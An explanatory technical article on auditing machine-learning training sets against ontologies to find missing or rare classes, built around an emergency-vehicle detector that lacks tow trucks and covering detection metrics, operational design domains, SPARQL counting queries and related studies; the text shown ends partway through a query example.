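# Checking training data against an ontology: domain completeness and class balance in safety-critical machine learning

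## What is checked, and why before training

Checking training data against an ontology is a way to find gaps in the examples a machine-learning system learns from. An ontology here is a machine-readable description of the kinds of thing in a domain, their properties and their relations. Before they train a model, developers can write down what it must recognise and under what conditions, turn the labels of the training set into a graph of facts, and query the graph for anything missing or too rare. Much of the work on the method concerns road vehicles and trains, where the finished system may fail to recognise an object that nobody thought to photograph.

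Suppose a detector must find emergency vehicles in images from a car's camera. Its developers gather several hundred photographs of ambulances, fire engines, police cars, rescue vehicles and mobile communications vehicles, but no tow trucks. The training software runs as usual because the label file does not record what is missing. The developers may discover the gap only when a car approaches a breakdown and its detector misclassifies the tow truck or fails to detect it.

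Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) built this case on purpose in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*. The method comes from the lead author's master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, Vonder Haar's *Defining Safe Training Datasets for Machine Learning Models Using Ontologies* (2023). For the 2024 study, the team assembled three sets of 504 images: one with all six categories of emergency vehicle, one without tow trucks, and one with tow trucks but without fog. They queried each set for gaps, then trained a detector on each to see whether the gaps mattered. The photographs came from Google Images, and the team added most of the blur, haze and poor contrast with software so that they knew exactly how degraded each picture was. They also assumed that the six categories should be equally common. Real proportions vary by city and state,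 and the team left it to others to find them. The study is a small proof of concept, with far fewer images than a commercial driving data set, but it shows every step of the method.

In July 2026 NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, announced that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), cars had blocked ambulances and failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The regulator identified no particular incidents, and the report does not trace the failures to training data. Some could come from planning, since a car can detect an ambulance and still plan a bad path around it.

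### How a detector learns, and how developers score it

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a confidence score. In supervised learning, people first draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each vehicle in each training image by hand and label it with the vehicle's class. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters until the network's boxes and classes match the handmade ones as closely as possible. Vonderhaar and colleagues used a detector of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which divides the image into a grid. The cell that contains an object's centre predicts its box and class, and the network processes all the cells in a single pass.

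Developers don't write a rule for what a tow truck looks like; the model learns it from examples. Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that when a test finds a mistake, there is therefore no line of code to correct, and no one knows which parameters to change. Developers who want different behaviour have to train the model again, usually on different examples. If the examples include no tow trucks, training can't adjust the parameters to recognise them, and the model will almost certainly never label anything a tow truck in use.

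Developers score a detector on labelled images that were not used in training. They usually count a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the handmade box reaches a chosen threshold. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the side, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. The prediction would count as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

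*A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) sets out the two basic scores. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right. Recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose the test images contain four ambulances, and the detector draws four boxes marked "ambulance". Ranked by confidence, the first, second and fourth boxes are correct, but the third is on a white delivery van. One ambulance has no box. That makes three true positives, one false positive and one false negative, so precision and recall are both 3/4.

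These figures depend on the minimum confidence that developers require to count a box. If they accept only the two most confident boxes, precision rises to 1 and recall drops to 1/2. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) gives a version that uses, at each level of recall, the highest precision the detector achieves at that level or any higher one. For the four ambulances, this precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and zero beyond that, because the detector never finds the remaining ambulance. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

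Mean average precision (mAP) is the plain average of AP over all classes. If ambulances score 0.69 and tow trucks score 0, the mAP over the two is 0.34. Published results usually state the IoU threshold. mAP@0.50 uses a single threshold of 0.5, while the stricter mAP@0.50:0.95 averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 (*Cognitive-YOLO*, 2025).

### What a good score can hide

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, weights each class by its share of the test set. Suppose a test has 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them tow trucks. A model that gets 95% of the other vehicles right and every tow truck wrong has an accuracy of 93.1%, less than two points below its score if it also got 95% of the tow trucks right. Mean average precision falls further because it weights every class equally. With five classes at 0.90 and tow trucks at zero, it falls from 0.90 to 0.75, and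 a table of average precision by class would show that tow trucks caused the drop.

Without the tow trucks in the test set, the average covers five classes instead of six, and the same detector scores 0.90.

Wiesbrock gives a milder version of the effect with a model that distinguishes dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has roughly three dogs to every four cats, and on that mixture the accuracy is 90.7%. All these figures are correct, because accuracy depends on the mix of classes in the test set as well as on the model. In the extreme case, a class is missing from the test set and the model's failures on it don't affect the score at all.

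Developers commonly gather one pool of labelled images and split it into a part for training and a part for assessment, so if the pool has no tow trucks, neither part does. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) concludes that this kind of assessment cannot detect misbehaviour caused by unbalanced or insufficient training data. Image conditions can also be missing from both parts. Vonderhaar and colleagues note that developers often train and validate only on clear pictures, and so get a high score that may drop sharply on blurred ones. Collecting the test images separately helps less if the same people use the same search terms or drive the same streets in the same month.

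An independent test set would reveal that the training data lacks tow trucks, but only if its designers thought to include them. To do that, they need a list of everything the test must contain. Once that list exists, there is little reason to train a model before checking the training data against the list.

Some safeguards operate after training, but Vonderhaar and colleagues consider them inadequate. A system can decline to answer when its confidence is low and hand control back to the driver. However, a network may be confidently wrong about a kind of object that was missing from its training data, and the driver may not have time to take over. Methods that explain a model's output, such as heat maps of the pixels that mattered, address only one decision at a time. These limits are fair reasons to check the data early, but not to drop the later safeguards, since a detector trained on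 plenty of tow trucks can still miss a particular one.

### Safety-critical use and the operational design domain

An application is safety-critical when a wrong output can lead to death or serious injury; Vonderhaar and colleagues also count serious damage to a person's livelihood. They define risk by the probability of a harmful event and its severity. Developers of a perception system can do little about severity, so they have to work on probability. Some of the uncertainty comes from random events, which they can't control (aleatoric uncertainty). The rest comes from a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), and more or better data can reduce it. A class without examples in the training data is a clear case of epistemic uncertainty.

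Which classes and conditions a data set needs depends on where the system will work. For automated driving, developers usually specify this with an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions they designed the system to operate in. The standard definition, from the engineering standard SAE J3016 and reproduced in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024), covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The example in the ISO vocabulary entry *operational design domain* is a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings. A training set for that feature could leave out fog but would still need tow trucks, because cars break down on freeways too.

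BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses the term "target operational domain" for the real conditions in the area of deployment, which may include some outside the operational design domain (ODD). A data set can match the ODD in every respect and still lack conditions that the system meets in use, such as fog for a car designed to drive in fair weather.

Regulations are beginning to address written ODDs. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft, summarised in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users. Someone still has to define the levels between a broad category like "other road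 users" and a specific one like "tow truck". The makers of data sets have often skipped that work. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of the field, found that many publications call their data "diverse" without stating explicit targets for covering the ODD.

### One fire engine, from taxonomy to query

The simplest way to fill in the levels is a taxonomy, a hierarchy built on the single relation "is a". In an example from Vonderhaar and colleagues, fire trucks are one kind of fire vehicle, and conventional fire engines are one kind of fire truck. A computer can derive from these two statements that every conventional fire engine is also a fire vehicle. But because a taxonomy only has the "is a" relation, it cannot record that the engine has a ladder.

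An ontology can include any relation its developers define, such as *has part*, *has colour* or *contained in*. It is usually built around a taxonomy. Wiesbrock and Großmann point to two further advantages over plain hierarchies: software can check an ontology for contradictions and derive new facts from those it contains.

Each statement is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "conventional fire engine, has part, ladder". The Resource Description Framework (RDF), maintained by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is the standard format for such data. Together, the triples form a graph in which each triple is an arrow from subject to object, labelled with the relation.

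So far the statements concern fire engines in general. A knowledge graph adds individuals. Vonderhaar and colleagues use the example of one particular red fire engine, built in 2009. With "engine 7" as its name, three triples describe it:

- engine 7, is a, conventional fire engine
- engine 7, has colour, red
- engine 7, built in, 2009

SPARQL is the standard language for querying such data. Three lines are enough to find every red fire engine in the graph:

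```
SELECT ?engine
WHERE { ?engine a :ConventionalFireEngine .
        ?engine :hasColour "red" . }
```

The word with the question mark is a blank, and the database finds every individual that can fill it so that both conditions match stored triples. Here it returns engine 7. The `a` means "is an instance of", and the colons stand for a longer web address, which a full query would give at the top. The version in general use is W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013).

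In a training set, the individuals are images, and a typical triple is "image 12, has part, tow truck". If no image shows a tow truck, no triple contains one, and someone who lists the classes in the graph will see adequate totals for five classes and no sign that one is missing. The name of the missing class has to come from outside the data, and the ontology's main role in the check is to supply it.

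### The check in four steps

1. Describe the domain. Developers write an ontology of the classes and conditions that the system must handle, drawing on public knowledge bases, research papers or their own expertise, and they set a target for how much of each the data should contain.
2. Convert the labels to triples. A program reads the label file and writes, for every image, one triple for each vehicle and each condition that the labellers recorded.
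3. Query the triples. For every class and condition in the ontology, a query counts the images that contain it, and the developers compare the count with the target.
4. Repair the data. Where a count is zero or too low, they collect, generate or relabel images, and then run the queries again.

In the tow-truck case, the ontology lists six categories of vehicle. Apart from tow trucks, the design called for about a hundred images of each category, so five queries should return about a hundred, and the query for tow trucks returns zero. The developers then collect images of tow trucks. They need to repeat all six queries afterwards, because a photograph of a tow truck at an accident is quite likely to include a police car, which raises that count too. The procedure requires labels, which limits it to supervised learning, but it does not require a trained model.

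## The ontology as a statement of what must be recognised

The check can find a missing class only if the ontology names it. Let *O* be the set of classes and conditions in the ontology, and *D* the set of classes and conditions that occur often enough in the data. The queries return *O* − *D*, the ones in the ontology that are missing or too rare in the data. Developers want to know *W* − *D*, where *W* is everything the system will have to recognise in use. The two results agree only as far as *O* matches *W*. If the ontology omits tow trucks, the queries will not report that the data lack them. If it includes racing cars, developers will collect pictures of them even though the vehicle will never meet one on the road.

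There is no finished list *W* to copy. Rabe points out in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* that current automotive safety standards concentrate on conventional software and give little guidance on data set quality or how to specify operational design domains. Developers therefore have to compile the list themselves from public knowledge bases, experts, large collections of text or, more recently, language model output.

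### Reusing public knowledge bases

Vonderhaar and colleagues started from the semantic web, Tim Berners-Lee's plan to publish the knowledge on the World Wide Web in a form that machines can query. The plan fell well short of covering the whole web, but it produced several large knowledge bases. The team chose KBpedia, which combines seven of them: Wikipedia, Wikidata, DBpedia, Schema.org, OpenCyc, GeoNames and UNSPSC, a classification of products and services. Its contents are already triples, so developers can copy classes and relations directly into their own ontology.

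KBpedia supplied the upper levels of the hierarchy. It had an entry for ambulances, for example, but none for a "rapid organ recovery ambulance" or for a medical vehicle that doesn't transport patients. The team followed KBpedia's links to Wikipedia for these. The ontology divides safety and rescue vehicles into the six categories used in the experiment, with ambulances under the broader heading of emergency medical services vehicles. Each category has an intended share of the data set, which the queries later use as a target. A few other entries, such as emergency lights, help describe the vehicles.

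Vonderhaar and colleagues built the ontology in Protégé, an editor from Stanford University. A new ontology in Protégé contains a single class, "Thing". Developers add narrower classes beneath it, and Protégé links each one to the class above with an "is a" relation. Developers can also define other relations between classes. The team took its other relations from Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), mainly "part of", "contained in" and their inverses, "has part" and "contains".

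BFO is an upper-level ontology, meaning it has only very general categories and none specific to vehicles or any other field. Its main division is between things that persist through time, such as a fire engine, and things that unfold in time, such as a rescue. Ontologies that share BFO's categories and relations are easier to join. The vehicle ontology was connected to a separate ontology of image quality in this way, with both the vehicle and the blur treated as parts of an image.

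An upper-level ontology can also expose ambiguities in the source material. In *Ontology of autonomous driving based on the SAE J3016 standard*, Trypuz, Kulicki and Sopek rebuilt the main vocabulary of driving automation on BFO and found that the standard blurs several distinctions, including the one between a role and the person who holds it. Under the standard, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. In BFO's terms, this is because a role depends on a person's circumstances, and this person is still in the circumstances of a driver.

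Emergency vehicles raise the same issue. A fire engine is a fire engine because of how it was built, even when it is parked. A volunteer firefighter's own car, with a flashing light on the dashboard, is an emergency vehicle only on the way to a fire. If developers define the class by how vehicles are built, they will leave such cars out of the ontology and probably out of the data. Developers still have to choose how to define the class, though BFO makes the choice easier to see.

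Vonderhaar and colleagues admit that the boundaries of a domain can be subjective. They argue that large existing knowledge bases save time, help to avoid mistakes at the boundaries and ensure that the domain is completely covered. The first two claims are reasonable, but the third is too strong. KBpedia's seven sources are not all independent, since DBpedia consists of data extracted from Wikipedia, and the team then used Wikipedia again for the details.

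The approach failed altogether for image quality, because KBpedia had nothing on the subject and the team found no other ontology to reuse. They made their own list from research papers: blur (including haze), contrast, illumination, occlusion and resolution. At the end of the study, they name reflections, rain and snow as useful additions. The check that their "full" data set passed therefore did not require any pictures taken in the rain.

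### Asking experts

Experts can start from the system's intended use instead of from an encyclopedia. Herrmann, Witt and colleagues, engineers at Bosch, Valeo, Understand AI and Stellantis, presented such a method in *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications* at DATE 2022, a European conference on electronic design. They analyse the environment in which a driving function will work and record the results as an ontology, including features that matter because the perception system is a neural network. For instance, whether a pedestrian's coat stands out from the wall behind may affect a detector more than a human driver.

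The team demonstrated the method by creating a synthetic test set for a case resembling those of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. They used the ontology to design new data, whereas Vonderhaar and colleagues used theirs to find faults in existing data. According to *One Ontology To Rule Them All* (2022), by Bogdoll and colleagues, the DATE ontology has 22 sub-ontologies and focuses on pedestrians, including partly hidden ones. Its structure follows the model from PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated driving.

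The PEGASUS model is one of several that divide a road scene into layers, which experts can fill in one at a time. A common version has six layers: the road, the structures beside it, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information such as radio messages to cars. Experts who work through the layers are unlikely to forget weather, because it has its own layer, but they could still forget tow trucks, which are only one kind of moving object.

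This weakness is hard to detect by comparing ontologies with each other. In *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems*, Cui, Dicheva and colleagues compared their ontology with two others: A.U.T.O., which implements the six-layer model, and OpenXOntology, from the automotive standards body ASAM. All three had a similar structure, so their headings revealed little about which was better, and the team proposed four numerical measures instead. One of these, the connectivity index, is the number of relations and constraints divided by the number of concepts. It can stay the same when a concept is missing. For example, an ontology with 100 concepts and 300 relations has an index of 3, and deleting the tow truck and its three relations leaves the index at 297/99, or 3.

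The other measures also concern the ontology's internal structure, such as how evenly its concepts are spread over the branches. None of them compares the ontology with what is on the road. Cui and colleagues recognise that nobody can claim an ontology is complete without a baseline ontology to compare it with.

Their ontology includes more than 200 constraints that exclude implausible scenes, such as a pedestrian crossing on a highway. They wrote these for generating simulations, but a check on training data needs similar constraints. Otherwise it could require images of combinations that never occur.

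### Mining text for "pedestrian"

Experts can agree fairly quickly on what a tow truck is, but "pedestrian" is harder to define. WordNet, a database of English words, defines a pedestrian as a "person who travels by foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs or on roller skates. It is also unclear whether a person wheeling a bicycle should count. In *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) looked for an answer in how people use the word.

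They searched Google's corpus of digitised books for verbs and nouns that occur within four words of "pedestrian", and added suggestions from two online tools for finding related words. After removing duplicates, they had 1,207 words. They scored each word by how similar its typical contexts are to those of "pedestrian", and kept the top 303, roughly a quarter.

Their first attempt to sort these words into topics failed. One group contained "arcade", "cobblestone", "elderly" and "intoxicated", and the team could not find a sensible name for it. They decided that the words had lost too much meaning outside a sentence, so they collected 1.3 million tweets that combined "pedestrian" with one of the words. Software sorted the vocabulary of the tweets into 30 topics, which the team named by hand. One was "disabled person needing help to cross". A parser then extracted subjects, verbs and objects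 from the tweets, which produced a graph of 78 entities and 339 relations, with triples such as "bus, hit, wheelchair".

The wheelchair was a useful find because four of the five well-known data sets of pedestrians and people that the team examined had no wheelchairs. The team later added some to a training set and retrained a detector. But people tweet about what they find worth mentioning, which is a poor guide to what a car's camera will see. Two of the 30 topics, "Uber accident" and "collapsing bridge", are not kinds of pedestrian. The bridge was probably included because "pedestrian" is also an adjective, as in "pedestrian bridge".

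To see how much of the graph appeared in existing data, the team ran image-captioning software on six data sets, including Caltech, CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, which contain street scenes recorded from cars. On average, only about 10 of the 78 entities and 3 of the 339 relations matched a caption word for word.

The team then matched entities to objects by similarity of meaning, and asked one doctoral researcher to judge the pairs. By those judgements, precision (roughly the share of the graph's entities with a counterpart in the images) was between 0.68 and 0.71, and recall (roughly the share of the detected objects with a counterpart in the graph) was between 0.52 and 0.63. Some of the matches the team highlights are very loose, such as "drunk" with a bottle and "fatality" with a motorcycle. A detector can't learn to recognise a drunk pedestrian from a picture of a bottle. Barzamini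 and colleagues do not claim that the graph is complete, and they consider any direct test of its completeness inconclusive.

### CADE, step by step

*CADE* (Concept Augmentation and Dataset Evaluation; Barzamini and Rahimi, 2022) automated more of the process and applied it to cars as well as pedestrians. It produces a hierarchy of topics, which is looser than an ontology with defined relations but is likewise used as a reference for judging data.

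1. Expand the word. The same books corpus and related-word tools supply 1,052 terms for "car" and 412 for "pedestrian". Merging different forms of the same word leaves 957 and 358.
2. Collect documents. A program looks up every term in Wikipedia and Britannica, and also enters it into Google as a "What is" question. This produced 130,964 documents about cars and 51,963 about pedestrians. Because the services limit the number of requests, the searches and downloads took about 277 hours.
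3. Turn sentences into vectors. A language model, retrained on the collected documents, represents each sentence as a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together.
4. Find clusters. One algorithm (UMAP) reduces the number of dimensions, and another (HDBSCAN) groups the points that lie densely together. Each group is a topic. There were 1,699 for cars and 843 for pedestrians, and merging the most similar ones left 920 and 452.
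5. Name the topics. Software picks out the words that are most characteristic of each cluster. The researchers then chose general names by hand, and gave whole branches headings such as "car racing" and "pedestrians with moving disabilities".
6. Describe the images. An object detector lists what it finds in each data set. Barzamini and Rahimi trained theirs on Visual Genome, a general collection of 108,077 images with detailed labels.
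7. Compare. A program searches the topics for the names of the detected objects. Topics without a match count as missing.

The last two steps differ from the check in the emergency-vehicle study, where the queries ran on labels that people had made. CADE doesn't need such labels, but it depends on the detector to recognise what is in the images.

Barzamini and Rahimi used CADE to audit 2,975 images from CityPersons, 23,892 from EuroCity and 4,285 from Caltech. All three data sets lacked 60% of the car topics and 48% of the pedestrian topics. The missing car topics included hatchbacks, coupés, several luxury makes and racing cars. The missing pedestrian topics included people with walking disabilities, people who read as they walk and people who walk at random.

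### How much the audit shows

Many of the topics have little to do with recognising cars or people, so the percentages are less alarming than they look. The branch on motor racing includes NASCAR, Ferrari and IndyCar, which a car on public roads does not need to recognise. The pedestrians who "walk at random" come from a cluster containing "stochastic", "Brownian", "Markov" and "diffusion", which are terms from the mathematics of random walks, used for example to describe how a particle drifts through a liquid. The cluster about people who read as they walk contains "Pulitzer", "novel" and "magazine", and more likely comes from pages about books.

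Another cluster, which the researchers link to communication systems in cars, includes "Linux" and the names of two Microsoft frameworks for writing device drivers. The software evidently did not distinguish device drivers from people who drive cars. Barzamini and Rahimi had recommended domain specifications partly to remove this sort of ambiguity, giving the example of "card", which can mean a playing card or a piece of computer hardware.

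The detector also introduces errors. It reported 81 kinds of object in CityPersons, 116 in EuroCity and 96 in Caltech, out of a list of 141. A topic without a word from that list counts as missing even if it appears in the images. If the detector labels every Cadillac "car", a data set full of Cadillacs will appear to have none. Barzamini and Rahimi acknowledge that some topics may be missing because of the detector's limited training.

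The check can also overstate coverage. The pedestrian topic on traffic includes "road", "lanes" and "cars", so almost any picture from a car's camera could count as covering it.

The researchers also asked five doctoral students in computer science to judge the topics. The students saw each topic's name and ten most important words, and marked the words they considered relevant to the name. They accepted 72% of the words for pedestrians and 78% for cars. This tests whether the words in a topic belong together. "Speedway", for example, fits very well under "car racing", but the students did not judge whether a self-driving car needs to recognise a speedway.

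CADE's *O* contains many things outside *W*, and its detector underestimates *D*. Both errors increase the number of missing topics, so 60% and 48% are not estimates of how much of the real world the data sets lack. CADE is more useful as a source of suggestions. Its finding about people with walking disabilities agrees with the earlier search for wheelchairs and deserves attention. A person could read through the topics and cross out irrelevant ones, such as motor racing and Brownian motion, in an afternoon. Barzamini and Rahimi spent some 277 hours of computer time gathering documents and less than five minutes choosing names for the topics.

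### Ontologies written by language models

A language model can draft an ontology for less than a dollar. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the quality of such drafts. It tests ontologies as checks on AI agents' answers, not on training sets, so the rates it reports do not show how many missing classes a generated ontology would find.

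In the paper's main experiment, agents built on seven language models answered 210 questions about UniProt, a public protein database, by writing SPARQL queries. Software compared the queries and their results with an ontology and flagged conflicts. In the paper's simplest example, an agent asks for the birth date of Dublin, which conflicts with an ontology in which only people have birth dates and no city is a person.

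The team compared the ontology that UniProt's curators publish with two kinds that take less work to produce. A program derived one from the database by recording every pattern that occurs at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the others from the same summary and a sample of entries. For some of these drafts, the team masked the names in the summary so that the model could not recall the published ontology.

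| Source of the ontology | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Published by the curators | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Generated, first draft | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Generated, second draft | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Generated, third draft | 43.4% | 24.3% |
| Generated with masked names (three drafts) | 5.0% | 1.8% |

An ontology written by experts may not match the things it describes. The curators' ontology flagged correct answers almost as often as wrong ones, partly because it didn't fit its own database. For example, it declares one property to be a floating-point number, although all 139 values in the data are integers. The team found a similar problem in Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, whose ontology leaves out four properties that the data use at least 15,000 times each.

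The same model wrote the first three generated drafts from the same summary, but the third flagged over seven times as many correct answers as the first. In a separate test on queries known to be correct, drafts by Opus flagged 10% on average, while drafts by two open-weight models flagged about 60%. Developers who want a model to write an ontology for a training set would benefit from requesting several drafts and comparing them. A class that appears in only one draft may be a mistake, or it may be a real class, such as tow trucks, that is missing from the others.

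The low false-alarm rate of the data-derived ontology does not carry over to training sets. When an agent queries a database, agreement with the database is some evidence that the query makes sense, but when a training set is checked, the data themselves are in doubt. An ontology derived from images without tow trucks will not include tow trucks, so checking the images against it will not reveal that they are missing.

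The same danger arises if a language model drafts the ontology from a summary of the data. The masked drafts kept 87–90% of the data-derived ontology's statements about which kinds of thing each property can connect, and added no new ones. For a training set, the model should therefore work from a description of the operational design domain, without seeing the data the developers have already collected.

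### The objection from omission

However developers obtain their ontology, a data set can only be complete relative to it. Of the gaps that matter, *W* − *D*, the queries find those that are in the ontology but cannot return those missing from both the ontology and the data, *W* − (*O* ∪ *D*). If developers delete tow trucks from the emergency-vehicle ontology, the data set without tow trucks passes, and a test set based on the same ontology will not expose the mistake.

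This objection is correct, and there is no way round it in principle, because proving that an ontology omits nothing would require the complete list *W*, which would make the ontology unnecessary. Developers can still look for omissions using methods that don't have the same gaps as the ontology.

One such method is hazard analysis, in which engineers start with a possible harm and work back to its causes. If the harm is a collision at the scene of a breakdown, engineers who ask what could be standing in the road will probably think of a tow truck, its operator and a warning triangle, even if their encyclopedia's article on rescue vehicles mentions none of them. Herrmann and colleagues connect their ontology to safety analysis for related reasons, but they also say that a comprehensive analysis first requires a description of the environment. Engineers therefore have to develop the ontology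 and the analysis together, adding to the ontology after each round of analysis. They can still miss a hazard that nobody has imagined.

Developers can also combine several sources and use the overlap between two of them to estimate roughly how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many appear in the next. In the 2021 pedestrian study, one related-word tool returned 453 words and the other 527, with 140 in common. If both had drawn at random from the same pool, the pool would contain about 453 × 527 / 140, or 1,705 words. Together the tools found 840, less than half. The true pool is probably larger, because the tools share some of their sources, which inflates the overlap. Most of the missing words, however, would be useless for training a detector.

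Developers can also draw on published literature. Bogdoll and colleagues designed a "master ontology" that can describe scenarios from all the common categories of corner case in earlier research. A corner case is a rare situation that is likely to be difficult for the system. Drawing on earlier research protects developers against forgetting situations that other researchers have already described, but it is less help with situations that are new to everyone.

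Finally, developers can revise the ontology after incidents. When NHTSA complained about driverless cars at emergency scenes, its list included flares, smoke and traffic cones, none of which would appear in an ontology of emergency vehicles alone. *A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline* describes a way to use such lessons. Experts describe a difficult situation, and the pipeline converts the description into the terms of an existing ontology from KI Absicherung, a German project on AI safety in cars. Developers can then search their data sets for matching scenes and measure how well a detector performs on them.

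Developers may learn that the ontology should include flares only after a car has driven over one. Adding "flare" to the ontology doesn't update the labels on old images, so a query for flares will return zero at first, even if dozens are visible. Someone will have to go through the images again, and until then the developers can only say that their data set passed against the previous version of the ontology.

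## From image labels to queries

Converting a training set's labels into triples that use the ontology's names is mostly routine. The queries need more care, because two that look almost the same can differ in whether they return a count of zero for a missing class or omit it.

### Annotation, export and conversion

Vonderhaar and colleagues labelled their images in Roboflow, an image annotation tool. Besides the usual bounding box for each vehicle, they drew boxes around the whole image to label conditions such as haze or low contrast. Roboflow can also split the labelled images into training, validation and test sets. Developers who use that feature should run the later queries on the training set alone, since a rare class can end up entirely in the other two.

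The team exported the labels as a CSV file, a plain-text table that links each image's file name to its labels. A simplified file might contain these lines for one image:

```
image,label
img05,FireEngine
img05,PoliceVehicle
img05,Night
```

A tool called Tarql turns such a table into triples. It runs a SPARQL query on the file and treats each column heading as a variable. The query is of the CONSTRUCT type, which returns new triples built from a template instead of a table of results:

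```
CONSTRUCT { ?img :hasPart [ a ?class ] . }
WHERE { BIND (IRI(CONCAT("urn:ev:", ?image)) AS ?img)
        BIND (IRI(CONCAT("urn:ev:", ?label)) AS ?class) }
```

The two BIND lines turn the text in each row into identifiers. The square brackets create a new, unnamed node for each row, which stands for one box in the image. The first row becomes two triples: image 5 has a part, and that part is a fire engine.

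Vonderhaar and colleagues used a simpler pattern without a node for the box. In their graph, the class itself is the object of "has part". They loaded the triples into GraphDB, a database for such data, and counted the images of tow trucks with this query:

```
SELECT (COUNT(?s) AS ?triples)
WHERE { ?s bfo:BFO_0000051 domain:Tow_Truck . }
```

`BFO_0000051` is the identifier for "has part" in Basic Formal Ontology. The team ran similar queries for the other categories and for every level of every image condition. The six categories and 24 levels give 30 counts per data set. The team lists automating the process as future work.

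The query returns 0 for the data set without tow trucks because of how SPARQL groups matches. A query that counts without a GROUP BY clause puts all its matches into a single group, according to W3C, so the database returns one row even if nothing matches. The query also returns 0, without an error message, if the developer misspells a label, for example by typing `TowTruck` when the labels contain `Tow_Truck`. The developer may then look for photographs that the set already has.

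The study's pattern can count images but not vehicles. A graph is a set of triples, so it cannot contain the same triple twice. An image with three police cars yields "image, has part, police vehicle" only once, just as an image with one police car does. To count both images and vehicles, developers need a node for each box.

### Ten invented images

A small example makes the differences between queries easier to see. Its ontology has four categories of vehicle, some narrower classes and two conditions:

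```
:EMSVehicle     rdfs:subClassOf :EmergencyVehicle .
:FireVehicle    rdfs:subClassOf :EmergencyVehicle .
:PoliceVehicle  rdfs:subClassOf :EmergencyVehicle .
:TowTruck       rdfs:subClassOf :EmergencyVehicle .
:Ambulance      rdfs:subClassOf :EMSVehicle .
:OrganAmbulance rdfs:subClassOf :Ambulance .
:FireTruck      rdfs:subClassOf :FireVehicle .
:FireEngine     rdfs:subClassOf :FireTruck .
:Haze           rdfs:subClassOf :Condition .
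:Night          rdfs:subClassOf :Condition .
```

The labels cover ten images, with one pair of brackets for each box:

```
:img01 :hasPart [ a :Ambulance ] .
:img02 :hasPart [ a :Ambulance ], [ a :Ambulance ], [ a :Night ] .
:img03 :hasPart [ a :EMSVehicle ], [ a :Haze ] .
:img04 :hasPart [ a :FireEngine ], [ a :FireEngine ] .
:img05 :hasPart [ a :FireEngine ], [ a :PoliceVehicle ], [ a :Night ] .
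:img06 :hasPart [ a :FireTruck ], [ a :Ambulance ] .
:img07 :hasPart [ a :PoliceVehicle ] .
:img08 :hasPart [ a :PoliceVehicle ], [ a :PoliceVehicle ],
                [ a :PoliceVehicle ], [ a :Night ] .
:img09 :hasPart [ a :PoliceVehicle ], [ a :Haze ] .
:img10 :hasPart [ a :PoliceVehicle ] .
```

There is no tow truck. In image 3, the labeller could tell that the vehicle belonged to the emergency medical services (EMS) but not what type it was, so they used the broader label.

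The examples require both listings to be loaded into the same database. The data and the queries need PREFIX lines at the top that bind `:` to `<urn:ev:>` and `rdfs:` to W3C's RDF Schema vocabulary. Some databases, including GraphDB, can derive broader types when they load data. The results below are for a database with this feature off.

### Counting images and counting vehicles

The simplest query counts ambulances:

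```
SELECT (COUNT(?image) AS ?n)
WHERE { ?image :hasPart ?box .
        ?box a :Ambulance . }
```

The result is 4. Each matching box produces a row, and image 2 has two ambulances, so the query counts that image twice. With `COUNT(DISTINCT ?image)`, the result is 3, the number of different images.

Either vehicles or images can be the right thing to count. A detector learns from each box, which is a reason to count vehicles. But the three police cars in image 8 share the same light, street and camera angle, and probably the same paint scheme, so the model learns less from them than it would from three cars in separate photographs. Developers who set a minimum should state whether it refers to vehicles or images.

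### Rolling subclasses up to their parents

A query for `:EMSVehicle` in the same form finds only image 3. The ambulances are EMS vehicles too, but the database matches the label as written and does not climb the hierarchy. A property path tells it to do so:

```
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?image) AS ?n)
WHERE { ?image :hasPart ?box .
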